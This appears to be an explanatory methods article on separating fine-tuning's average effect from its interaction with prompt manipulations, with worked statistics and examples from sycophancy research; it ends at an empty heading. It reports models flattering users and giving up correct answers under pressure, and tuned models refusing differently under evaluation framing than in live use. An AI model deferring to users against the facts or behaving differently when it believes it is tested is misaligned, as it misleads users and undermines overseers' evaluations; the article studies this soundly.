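# Estimating how fine-tuning changes a model's response to inputs, not just its average output

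## Average shifts and changed responses

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, more selective body of text than the one it first learned from. It can change how often the model gives a certain answer, and also how much the answer depends on the prompt, for instance on whether the user has already voiced an opinion. A study can establish the first change without showing whether the second occurred. The second needs its own design and test because it is a claim about the combined effect of training and input.

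A large language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, list the usual stages of building such a model: pretraining on a large and varied body of text; supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates curated pairs of instructions and responses; and preference alignment, in which it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Pretraining produces the *base model*, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. *Post-training* is all later training, and a *tuned model* is a base model that has been through post-training or fine-tuning. The chat assistants most people know are tuned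 models. Several developers publish both versions, so outsiders can compare their responses to the same questions.

### How an answer becomes a number

The comparison requires numbers, but a language model produces text. One way to get numbers is to sample, which means running the same prompt several times and counting how often an answer comes up. This works because the model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, drew seven responses to every prompt.

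With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can get a graded measure from only one pass by reading the probability that the model gives to "A", "B" and so on at the point where the answer should begin. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They checked whether the most likely letter was also the one the model went on to write, and found that it was on at least 98.5% of prompts, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

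Free-text responses must be read and labeled, usually by a second language model called the judge. The judge receives a response and a rule and returns a label such as "refusal". Judges also introduce error. Burnat and Davidson had two judge models label the same 5,040 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement was +0.42 for one of the models under test and −0.24 for another. In effect, one judge labeled responses by whether they helped with a harmful task, and the other by whether they contained unsafe material.

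Whichever method is used, the result is often a probability or a share, which must lie between 0 and 1. Many researchers therefore convert a probability p to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes about 1.1, and 99% becomes about 4.6.

### Response effect, average shift, interaction

An *item* is one question, task or text that the researchers give the models in every condition. A *manipulation* is a deliberate change to the prompt that leaves the item the same. Yao and colleagues, for example, presented each multiple-choice question once on its own and once after a line such as "I think the answer is B". The *response effect* is how much a manipulation changes one model's output.

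Write B0 and B1 for the base model's output without and with the manipulation, and T0 and T1 for the tuned model's. Then:

- the base model's response effect is B1 − B0, and the tuned model's is T1 − T0;
- the *average shift* is the difference between tuned and base output, averaged over the conditions: [(T0 − B0) + (T1 − B1)] / 2;
- the *interaction* is the tuned model's response effect minus the base model's: (T1 − T0) − (B1 − B0).

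*Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, describes an interaction as the effect of one variable depending on another. Either variable can come first. The last formula rearranges to (T1 − B1) − (T0 − B0), so asking whether training changed the response to the prompt is the same as asking whether the effect of training depends on the prompt.

In a made-up example, a base model agrees with a claim 20% of the time, and 30% of the time when the user endorses it. Post-training might produce either of two tuned models.

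| | User gives no opinion | User endorses the claim | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Tuned model, case A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Tuned model, case B | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

In case A, the tuned model agrees more often both with and without the user's endorsement. The average shift is 30 percentage points, and the interaction is zero in percentage points but not in log-odds. In case B, the average shift is 37.5 points and the interaction is 15 points. The user's endorsement changes the tuned model's agreement rate two and a half times as much as it changes the base model's.

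A study that used only prompts without an opinion would find a rise from 20% to 50% in both cases and could not tell them apart. A study that used only prompts with an endorsement would find a rise from 30% to 75% in case B. But it would find the same rise for a tuned model that goes from 65% without an opinion to 75% with an endorsement, and that model responds to endorsement no more than its base does. Adding more items would not help, because the study needs both conditions.

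Yang and colleagues traced *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, through the training stages of three open model families. One of their tests, ELEPHANT, consists of requests for advice and similar posts, and a judge labels whether the response validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. From base to final model, the combined score rose from 41% to 75% in one family, from 53% to 87% in another and from 48% to 74% in the third. None of the prompts behind that score is paired with a version that removes the user's stake in the matter, so the rise could come from a model that writes warmer prose to everybody or from one that reacts more strongly to a user's wish for approval. The score can still show at which training stage it goes up, which is what Yang and colleagues asked, but it cannot show whether the model's response to that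 wish changed.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring the response effect. The user describes a personal background and beliefs and asks which of two stances the model supports, and the score is the share of answers that match the user's views. If users on each side of a question appear equally often, a model that ignores the user scores 50%, whatever its own opinions. The score's excess over 50% is then half the response effect. Base models scored 71 to 72% and final models 92 to 94%, so on that assumption the rise is a large interaction.

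### What depends on the distinction

The difference between an average shift and a changed response matters in safety testing. Burnat and Davidson gave 20 items to the base and tuned versions of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They told the model that the request was part of an internal safety evaluation, that a user had sent it in a live interaction, or that it was a standalone request. Post-training raised refusals by 33.6 percentage points under the evaluation framing, 18.6 under the live framing and 21.8 under the neutral one. The average shift is about 25 points, but a developer who tested only with evaluation-style prompts would overstate the increase in refusals in live use by 15 points. This gap is the interaction between post-training and framing: moving from the live to the evaluation framing lowered the base model's refusals by 10.7 points and raised the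 tuned model's by 4.3.

With only twenty items, the estimates are uncertain. The *standard error* of an estimate is roughly how much it would vary between repetitions of the study. The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true value were zero. For the evaluation framing against the neutral one, Burnat and Davidson estimated an interaction of 0.48 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.050, which is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The tuned model's own 4.3-point difference had a p-value of 0.14, so the evidence for the apparent change of direction is weaker than the evidence for the interaction. When the second judge labeled the responses as safe or unsafe, the difference between the base and tuned models was no longer statistically clear.

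In research on sycophancy, distinguishing an average shift from a changed response helps show where the behavior comes from, and so which stage of training to repair. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) put pressure on base and tuned models to give up correct answers. The share of answers that flipped to the false option was 23.3% in the base models and 16.3% in the tuned ones. The paper splits the difference between the models under pressure into the part that was there before any pressure and the part that the pressure added, which is the interaction. The tuned models kept more correct answers because they started with a much larger lead for the correct answer, by a median of 10.75 in log-odds. Their response to pressure was actually larger than the base models' by 2.67 in raw log-odds, mostly because all their log-odds were more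 spread out.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report nearly the opposite. They too paired each prompt with a version that lacked the misleading cue, and four of their five base models flipped only 0.2 to 4% as often as the tuned versions. They conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. Yao and colleagues measured changes in log-odds and found that a claim in the prompt already moves every base model, and that base and tuned models rank sources in much the same order of persuasiveness. The choice between flips and log-odds explains only part of this conflict, because in Yao and colleagues' single-message prompts the tuned models generally flipped less than their bases. The two groups also used different cues and prompt formats. Evidence from inside the networks points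 to a middle position. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the components carrying a user's stated opinion exist in the base model, and that post-training amplifies them while barely changing how the model retrieves the answer.

### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

Researchers who write that tuning made a model "more sensitive" or "less sensitive" may mean any of three findings. One is the changed response effect defined above, in which a specific manipulation, such as a user's endorsement, shifts the tuned model's output more or less than it shifted the base model's. This effect has a direction and applies only to that manipulation, so tuning can make a model respond more to endorsement and less to a bribe.

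The word can also refer to *discrimination*, how well a model's answers separate two classes of input. Psychologists measure this with d' ("d-prime"), which does not depend on how readily the model gives one answer or the other. It is zero when the answers do not separate the classes and negative when they separate them in the wrong direction. To measure it, the researcher asks the same question about different inputs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56).

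In the same study, Laubrock also added a sentence to the prompt that put the share of AI texts at either 20% or 80%. An ideal observer's log-odds would shift by 2.77 between the two statements. The base models shifted by 6 to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six families shifted by more than the full amount. On average, post-training made the models less sensitive to the texts themselves and more sensitive to the stated share of AI texts, so reporting that "sensitivity changed" would be true but uninformative without specifying what the models were sensitive to.

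*Wording sensitivity* is the spread of a model's scores across prompts that mean the same thing. It measures the size of the variation, not its direction or the effect of any particular wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had models judge whether a passage answers a search query, gave them the instruction in several paraphrases, and took the standard deviation of the scores. Fine-tuning on the task cut that figure by 54 to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but made no clear difference at 8 billion. Broader instruction tuning can increase sensitivity. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventionally instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive to rewordings, misspellings and changes of format than their base models. Neither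 result shows whether those models would give way to a user's opinion, because a model could score the same under every paraphrase of an instruction and still change its answer whenever the user endorses a different one.

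## Asking the base model and the tuned model the same question

An interaction shows the effect of training only if researchers give the base and tuned models the same prompts and score them the same way. This is hard to do with a base model and a chat assistant. Developers train assistants on conversations in a *chat template*, a fixed layout with special markers at the start and end of each user and assistant turn. Researchers usually prompt a base model with plain text that stops where the answer belongs, for instance after "Answer:".

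Researchers often give each model the format that suits it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does so in its main comparison because this is closest to how people use the models. This is reasonable for testing which model does better in ordinary use, but it changes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the format at once, so an interaction could come from either. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, given plain text, used the word "experience" in 15% of its answers to introspective prompts, while the tuned version, given its template, used it in 35%. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template.

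### Separating the weights from the template

Running the tuned model on plain text as well separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format. Only the weights differ between the base and tuned models on plain text, and only the format differs when the tuned model is run on plain text and then in its template. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested these three conditions on eight pairs of models with up to 9 billion parameters, sampling ten responses to each of 40 prompts in every condition. A judge model labeled whether each response denied or limited the model's own inner experience ("I'm just a language model") or claimed some ("I feel").

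| Prompts that invite self-reference | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response disclaims inner experience | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Response claims inner experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers, 24 points came with the new weights and 17 with the template. On plain text, the tuned models claimed experience almost three times as often as their base models. Adding the template then lowered the tuned models' rate by 14 points to 1%, below the base models' 5.5% on plain text. Comparing only the base models on plain text with the tuned models on the template would therefore wrongly suggest that the new weights suppressed these claims.

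The method that splits these average shifts can also split an interaction. Maczan's judge also rated how strongly each response referred to the model itself, from 0 to 2. On factual control questions, every cell scored about 0. On prompts inviting self-reference, the scores were 0.72, 1.27 and 1.90, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt grew by 1.18 from the first cell to the last. About 0.55 of that growth came with the weights and 0.63 with the template. For open-ended prompts such as "There is no user request. Generate.", the growth was 0.59, and the template accounted for 0.54 of it. This comparison is looser than one that holds the item fixed, because it uses different kinds of prompt rather than the same prompt with and without an inserted line.

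The three cells measure the effect of the weights only on plain text, and few people use an assistant in that format. A tuned model may also behave oddly on plain text. Yao and colleagues found that the tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters barely responded to a user's suggestion in that format. The suggestion moved its log-odds by 0.75, while the model's own answer had a lead of 10.4. Without a fourth cell, the base model inside the chat template, nobody can tell whether the template would have had the same effect before post-training.

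Yao and colleagues tested both the base and tuned models with and without the template. The template changed the base models' typical lead by less than 0.5 in log-odds, except in Llama-3.1, where the lead fell by up to 1.3. In the tuned Mistral model, the template raised the lead from 5–8 to 14–16. So the template had its largest effects when combined with tuned weights, at least on the size of the lead.

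The fourth cell is not always usable. Qwen3-1.7B's base model wrote gibberish when *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* put it in a chat format. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) put the same base model in the tuned version's template but read its scores for possible next tokens instead of letting it write. This also avoids the problem that base models do not produce the end-of-turn marker and so run on to the length limit. But a researcher using this method can get a precise number from a model that might not have written a sensible reply.

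Switching from plain text to the chat template may change the size of the difference between a base model and its tuned version without changing its direction, and an interaction estimate depends on that size. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models in both formats. The tuned model agreed better with a reference ranking than its base did at every size and in both formats, but the template greatly enlarged the margins of two tuned models. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), an edit to a model's internal state redirected its answer to a chosen fact in the prompt. With the tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the edit worked in 72.2% of cases on plain text and 48.0% in the template.

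The problem disappears if the model before fine-tuning is already an assistant. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from chat models, trained variants with a "Thinking" or "Feeling" personality, and gave all of them the same prompts. In one task the model chose between machines with known past payouts. With an instruction to be logical, the starting Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-observed machine 78.6% of the time, up from 74.3%, while the Feeling variant went from 31.3% to 66.3%. The instruction's effect was about 31 percentage points larger in the Feeling variant, and the template cannot explain this interaction. However, the design shows only the effect of the extra training, not that of the original post-training.

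### Neutral prompts, wordings, answer order and judges

Even in a single format, a response effect depends on which neutral condition the researchers use. Yao and colleagues compared each suggestion with the bare question and with a sentence that only mentions an option, such as "One of the listed options is B". The mention doesn't endorse B, yet it moved the models toward B 50% to 100% as much as a professor's endorsement did. The professor's or the user's opinion added only about 1 in log-odds to the effect of the mention in the base models, but 2 to 4 in the released versions of three model families. The mention is therefore a better baseline than the bare question for studying deference. For objections raised after the model had answered, the matching neutral message was "Please give your final answer."

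If the opinion appears in only one phrasing, a base model that handles that phrasing badly will seem unresponsive to opinions. Researchers can avoid this by using several paraphrases and giving both models each one with and without the opinion. Yao and colleagues wrote two versions of each suggestion and assigned them to items by a fixed rule, so every model received the same version on the same item. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but measuring how much the effect varies with wording on a given item would require both versions on every item.

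Answer order matters because models tend to favor certain option labels whatever the options contain, as *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. If a base model usually picks "A" and the user's opinion usually names A, the opinion can do little to raise the model's agreement rate. Post-training that only removes this habit could then seem to create a response to the opinion. Yao and colleagues rotated the options so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often. Laubrock averaged over both answer orders and used identical plain prompts for base and tuned models in the main comparisons.

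A judge model that labels free text should not be shown the manipulation. A judge given "I'm sure the answer is B" in the prompt may become more likely to accept B. If that happens more often with a tuned model's fluent prose than with a base model's rambling, the judge's error will bias the estimated interaction. Giving the judge only the item and the response, without the user's opinion or any sign of which model wrote the text, is a partial remedy, since a response that begins "You're right that it's B" still reveals the condition. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

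### How random answers create an interaction

A researcher has to check how large the probabilities of the listed answers are before trusting them. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), Laubrock uses the term *option mass* for the total probability on the permitted answers before they are rescaled to sum to 100%. If a model gives 2% to "A", 1% to "B" and 97% to other continuations, rescaling gives 67% for "A" and 33% for "B", which looks like a clear preference. Laubrock excluded conditions with an option mass under 30% from the statistical comparisons.

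Base models fail this kind of check more often than tuned models. In survey experiments, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found a much larger share of invalid responses from base models. Yao and colleagues had their models write out answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the chat format, Mistral's base model gave no recognizable letter on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 0.3% for its tuned version. The base model failed on 16.0% of a subset that included negated suggestions ("I think the answer is not B"), so the failure rate can also depend on the prompt.

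Such failures can create an apparent interaction where none exists. This would happen if a user's opinion raised agreement from 30% to 50% in both models whenever they answered the question, but 40% of the base model's answers were coin flips.

| | No opinion | User's opinion | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Base model, genuine answers (60% of the total) | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
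| Base model, coin flips (40% of the total) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Base model, as measured | 38% | 50% | 12 points |

The measured interaction is 8 points, and all of it comes from noise in the base model's answers. If a share r of the answers is random in both conditions, the measured response effect is (1 − r) times the true one. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. It usually makes post-training appear to have made the model more responsive, and it can also hide a real decline. If the tuned model's true effect were 12 points and the base model's 20, their measured effects would be identical.

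Counting off-format answers as disagreement causes the same distortion, because the base model's rates become 18% and 30%, again 12 points apart. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports invalid answers separately and leaves them out of the denominator, so a refusal counts neither as resisting a misleading cue nor as following it. In the example, this restores the 20-point difference if invalid answers are equally common across items and conditions. If the model gives invalid answers mostly on hard questions, where opinions have the most influence, the remaining answers will understate the effect.

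Invalid answers can also create the appearance of a response effect. Suppose a base model agrees in half of its valid answers, whether or not the prompt includes an opinion, and adding the opinion raises the share of valid answers from 60% to 80%. If invalid answers count as disagreement, measured agreement rises from 30% to 40%, although agreement among valid answers stays at 50%.

Random answers in the correct format are harder to detect, because a random "B" looks like any other "B" and the model may still put close to 100% of its probability on the listed options. Changing the order of the options helps, because a model that picks the second option in either order is not responding to their content. Researchers can also include easy items and check that accuracy on them is well above chance.

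Formatting alone can account for large differences between training stages. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) reports that Qwen, before reinforcement learning, often finished a solution and then started a new user turn, which made the scoring program fail and Qwen's measured accuracy collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding any answer the scoring program could read, right or wrong, improved results on the mathematics test MATH500 by about 29%. Rewarding correct answers improved them further, so formatting was only part of the gain.

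### Math problems with and without worked examples

Whether a base model or its tuned version scores higher can depend on the prompt. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight such pairs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They gave the models each problem either alone (*zero-shot*) or after eight worked examples (*few-shot*), and counted it as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs zero-shot, by up to 32.7 percentage points. With eight examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four.

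For Qwen3-14B, the examples raised the tuned model's score from 67.0% to 97.4% and lowered the base model's from 97.7% to 96.2%. The difference between these two changes, the interaction, is 32 points. It is positive in all eight pairs and ranges from 2 to 33 points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models depend more on examples.

Their procedure allows other explanations because it handled the base and tuned models differently. The base models' 20 attempts each started from a different likely first token. The tuned models were sampled normally at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that their attempts must have been nearly identical. Varied attempts help most when a single attempt is likely to fail, so even a constant difference in sampling can appear as an interaction. The tuned models also had to reply in JSON, which a program repaired and read. For the base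 models, a small language model that did not see the question extracted the first final answer from the text.

Some of the tuned models' zero-shot failures may therefore be formatting failures that the examples corrected. We cannot tell from the scores how much was due to formatting and how much to a greater need to see worked reasoning. Scoring clearly mattered on Math-500, a harder test, where the base Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another. The GSM8K results do show that a ranking under one prompt format may not hold under another. To show that tuning increased the dependence on examples, the study would need to use the same plain prompt, sampling method and answer extraction for both models, and test the tuned model in its chat template as a third condition. Munjal and colleagues leave identical sampling to future work.

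### An opinion without "I" or "you"

The same words can be a different manipulation for a base model than for a tuned one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looked in Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry a user's opinion to the answer. The main experiments used tuned models and the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)". In a chat, "I" is the user, but to a base model it could be anyone, including the person who goes on to answer. For the base model, the researchers therefore replaced the opinion with a bare assertion, "The answer is (B).", and they reran the tuned model with the same phrasing.

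They then measured how much each head's output accounted for the switch to the wrong answer. The ten strongest opinion-carrying heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. To study the heads that retrieve the answer, the researchers used prompts without an opinion and changed the correct letter by swapping it with the letter of a wrong option. The ten strongest of these heads had nearly the same average effect on that change in both models, 0.118 and 0.117. Rerunning the tuned model removed the difference in phrasing, but that model kept its chat template while the base model read plain text, so the design includes only the outer two of the three cells.

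The retrieval heads did not change, so the template probably did not enlarge every effect. It could still have changed the effect of the opinion alone, because it places the assertion in a user's turn and so gives it a speaker. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo-2's base model, where the relative influence of the user's and a professor's opinions reversed on plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels.

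Rephrasing also limits what the result can show. After "The answer is (B).", a prompt that ends with "The answer is (" encourages any text predictor to repeat the B, whether or not it would defer to a person. Yao and colleagues instead kept "I think the answer is B" for their base models, which preserves the wording at the risk that its meaning differs between the base and tuned models. They also included the impersonal "The answer is B", so comparing responses to the two sentences within each model can show how much attributing the answer to a speaker adds to the effect.

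## Additive models, interaction models and how to test between them

Once a base model and its tuned version have answered the same items in the same format, a regression can separate the average shift from the interaction. A regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables, plus random error. Let y be the output, for instance the percentage of answers that agree with the user. Let *tuned* be 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model, and let *manipulation* be 0 for prompts without the user's opinion and 1 for prompts with it. The *additive model* is

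y = b0 + b1·tuned + b2·manipulation

Here training can shift the output and so can the opinion, but the opinion must have the same effect, b2, on both models. The *interaction model* drops that restriction by adding the product of the two variables, which equals 1 only when the tuned model gets a prompt with the opinion:

y = b0 + b1·tuned + b2·manipulation + b3·tuned·manipulation

### What the coefficients mean

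Putting 0 and 1 into the interaction model gives the expected output in each of the four cells.

| | No opinion | Opinion | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | b0 | b0 + b2 | b2 |
| Tuned model | b0 + b1 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 | b2 + b3 |

The interaction, b3, also called the *difference of differences*, is the tuned model's response effect minus the base model's. In the made-up case B, the base model agreed 20% and 30% of the time and the tuned model 50% and 75%, so b0 is 20, b1 is 30, b2 is 10 and b3 is 15.

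The other coefficients are easy to misread. With 0/1 coding, b1 is the gap between the models when the user gives no opinion (30 points), not the average shift (37.5 points), and b2 is the response effect of the base model alone. *Centred coding* uses −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. Then b1 is the average shift of 37.5, b2 is the average of the two response effects, 17.5, and b3 stays at 15. Some software uses −1 and +1, which shrinks b3 to a quarter of the interaction, or 3.75. To compare interaction coefficients from two papers, readers therefore need to know which coding each paper used.

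The additive model, fitted to the same four percentages, predicts 16.25, 33.75, 53.75 and 71.25, so it is off by 3.75 points in every cell. The interaction model necessarily fits all four exactly, because it has four coefficients for four averages. To choose between the models, we need to know whether the additive model's errors are larger than the noise in the data would produce. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, describe two ways to test this, which are to compare the fit with and without the interaction term or to estimate the term itself. They also regret the word "interaction", because it suggests that two causes act on each other when it only means that their effects are not additive. Whether the effects are additive can depend on the scale, for instance on whether y is a percentage or log-odds.

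The test does not require regression software. A researcher can compute the difference of differences for each item and average it over items, which gives b3 when every item appears in all four cells. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) does this for pairs of models on 18 tasks in two conditions. If the conditions were interchangeable, each task's difference of differences would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. There are 2^18 (262,144) ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of them that put the average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

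The manipulation can also have several categories. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can infer facts about made-up things from connecting words such as "because" and "although". Its statistical model of accuracy crosses instruction tuning with the type of connective, so it has a separate interaction coefficient for each type except the baseline.

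### Graded manipulations and straight lines

Some manipulations vary in strength, such as the number of people who endorse an answer. If x is that number, the same equation gives the base model a slope of b2 and the tuned model a slope of b2 + b3, so b3 is the difference between the slopes. The coefficient b1 is the gap between the models at x = 0, which may lie outside the range the study tested. Subtracting the average of x from every value makes b1 the gap at the average x.

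This version assumes that each unit of x has the same effect. Rohrer and Arslan warn that this assumption can fail, and that estimates can mislead in parts of the range with few data points. Suppose a base model agrees 30% of the time at each of five increasing strengths of endorsement, while its tuned version agrees 30%, 45%, 50%, 45% and 30% of the time. The best straight line through the tuned model's results is flat, so the estimated b3 is zero even though the two models respond differently.

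Real prompts can also produce a step. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, uses objections of four strengths, from a plain "are you sure?" to a fake citation. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model's final answer matched the user's assertion 58.9%, 61.6%, 78.4% and 83.3% of the time. A straight line fitted to these rates rises 9 points per level, but almost 17 of the 24 points come between the second and third levels. At the third level, objections raised after the model's answer start to name a specific alternative, so the "strength" scale contains a second manipulation. Giving each level its own coefficient would reveal the step, but it requires three interaction terms instead of one. Plotting the averages before fitting a model would also reveal it, with almost no effort.

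### Significant in one model but not in the other

The most common error in this kind of analysis is to test the response effect separately in each model and conclude that training changed it because it is significant in the tuned model but not in the base model. Suppose a user's opinion raises agreement by 10 points in the tuned model and by 6 in the base model, each with a standard error of 4. The tuned model's effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012) and the base model's is 1.5 (p = 0.13). The interaction is the difference between these effects, 10 − 6 = 4 points. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The p-value is therefore 0.48 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 15 points, so there is almost no evidence that the models differ.

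Two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing significantly from each other, even when neither p-value is borderline. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and call the second strong, but the two estimates are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

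Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, measured how often researchers make this mistake. They read 513 articles on behavioral, systems and cognitive neuroscience in five leading journals and found 157 that made a comparison where the error was tempting. Of these, 78 tested the interaction and 79 only compared significance levels. In about a third of the 79, the missing test would clearly have supported the claim. In another 120 articles, on cellular and molecular neuroscience, they found at least 25 with the error and none that compared effects correctly. They did not measure how common the error is in research on language models, but it is just as tempting when a paper reports separate p-values for base and tuned models.

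Testing each model separately can also miss a difference between them. If the opinion moved one model by +7 points and the other by −7, each with a standard error of 4, neither effect would be significant (p = 0.08 for each), but the 14-point difference between them would be (p = 0.013).

Testing each model separately can give unstable results, as a comparison of two tuned models by Gupta, Jindal and colleagues shows. They moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 shared multiple-choice items, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection by 19.0 points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. The p-value for Qwen2.5 is 0.046 on those items and 0.085 on all 42 that the model could answer. For Qwen3, two tables in the paper give different p-values, 0.017 and 0.10. Depending on which p-values are used, the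 effect is significant at the 0.05 level in both models, one or neither. The direct test compares the two shifts item by item and finds a difference of 26.8 points (p = 0.0059, before any correction for the number of tests). Pairing by item also removes differences in item difficulty.

### Claims that nothing changed

A non-significant interaction does not show that training left the response unchanged, because a small or noisy study can miss even a large change. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, criticize an example of this mistake. An earlier study investigated why language models predict text less well in languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts, than in languages such as Spanish. After an adjustment for the amount of training data, the gap had a p-value of 0.077, and the study concluded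 that the gap was gone and that data size had caused it. A p-value of 0.077 does not show that the gap was gone. To attribute the gap to data size, the study would have needed to compare the gap directly with and without the adjustment, but it had also changed the languages, vocabularies and training texts between its two analyses.

A claim of no change needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest interaction that would be too small to matter. Two tests then check whether the data rule out an interaction below the negative margin and one above the positive margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the interaction is equivalent to zero within that margin. This requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the negative and positive margins. In the example with effects of 10 and 6, the 90% interval for the interaction runs from −5.3 to 13.3 points.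 The narrowest margin the study could pass is therefore 13.3 points, which is larger than the tuned model's entire response effect, so the study hasn't shown that the response stayed the same. It hasn't shown a change either, because the interval includes zero.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether models performed equivalently on English and Korean puzzles, with a margin of 10 percentage points, and all 12 models above floor level passed. Four of them also showed a statistically significant gap between the languages on the tasks with matched items, but none of those gaps exceeded 4.8 points.

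Few published claims of equivalence come with a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, whose weights are stored with less precision, performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. The paper also shows why equal averages are weak evidence that two models behave alike. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points on GSM8K, but switching from one to the other changed 9.1% of the problems from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. An average interaction of zero could likewise hide changes on individual items.

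The margin in an equivalence test should be based on what would matter in use, and many tests are open to dispute on this point. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues set a margin of 4.5 points for one comparison but 15.2 for another with fewer items. A margin that grows as the sample shrinks reflects the study's precision rather than the effect's importance, and they rightly call the second result unresolved. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the narrowest one its data support, so readers must decide whether it is narrow enough.

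Finding a significant effect in one model and confirming a null in the other does not replace a test of the interaction. When Gupta, Jindal and colleagues moved the format instruction in SycEval's free-text version, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often (p = 0.0025), while Qwen3-4B's change of 0.7 points passed an equivalence test with a 4.5-point margin. That margin allows a true effect in Qwen3 almost as large as the one estimated for Llama. The direct comparison found a difference of 6.1 points (p = 0.0475), which is much weaker evidence that the models differ than the two separate results suggest.

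### A changed slope is not a changed correlation

Some studies correlate a graded manipulation with the output in each model and compare the correlations rather than the slopes. This can give a different answer, because a correlation also depends on how much the two variables vary. Rohrer and Arslan give the relation for one predictor as r = b·σx/σy, where b is the slope and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the predictor and the outcome.

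Suppose each step of endorsement adds 1 to the log-odds of agreement in both the base and the tuned model, and endorsement has a standard deviation of 1 step. If other differences between items have a standard deviation of 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one, the correlation between endorsement and log-odds is 0.71 in the base model and 0.32 in the tuned one. Endorsement has the same effect on both models but accounts for a smaller part of the variation in the tuned one. This could realistically happen in practice, since De Marez and colleagues found that log-odds were more spread out in tuned models. Researchers should therefore compare slopes to find out whether an opinion moves the tuned model further. If they also want to know whether the remaining variation has changed, they can model its standard deviation directly, as Rohrer and Arslan suggest.

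### Repeated words in base and tuned models

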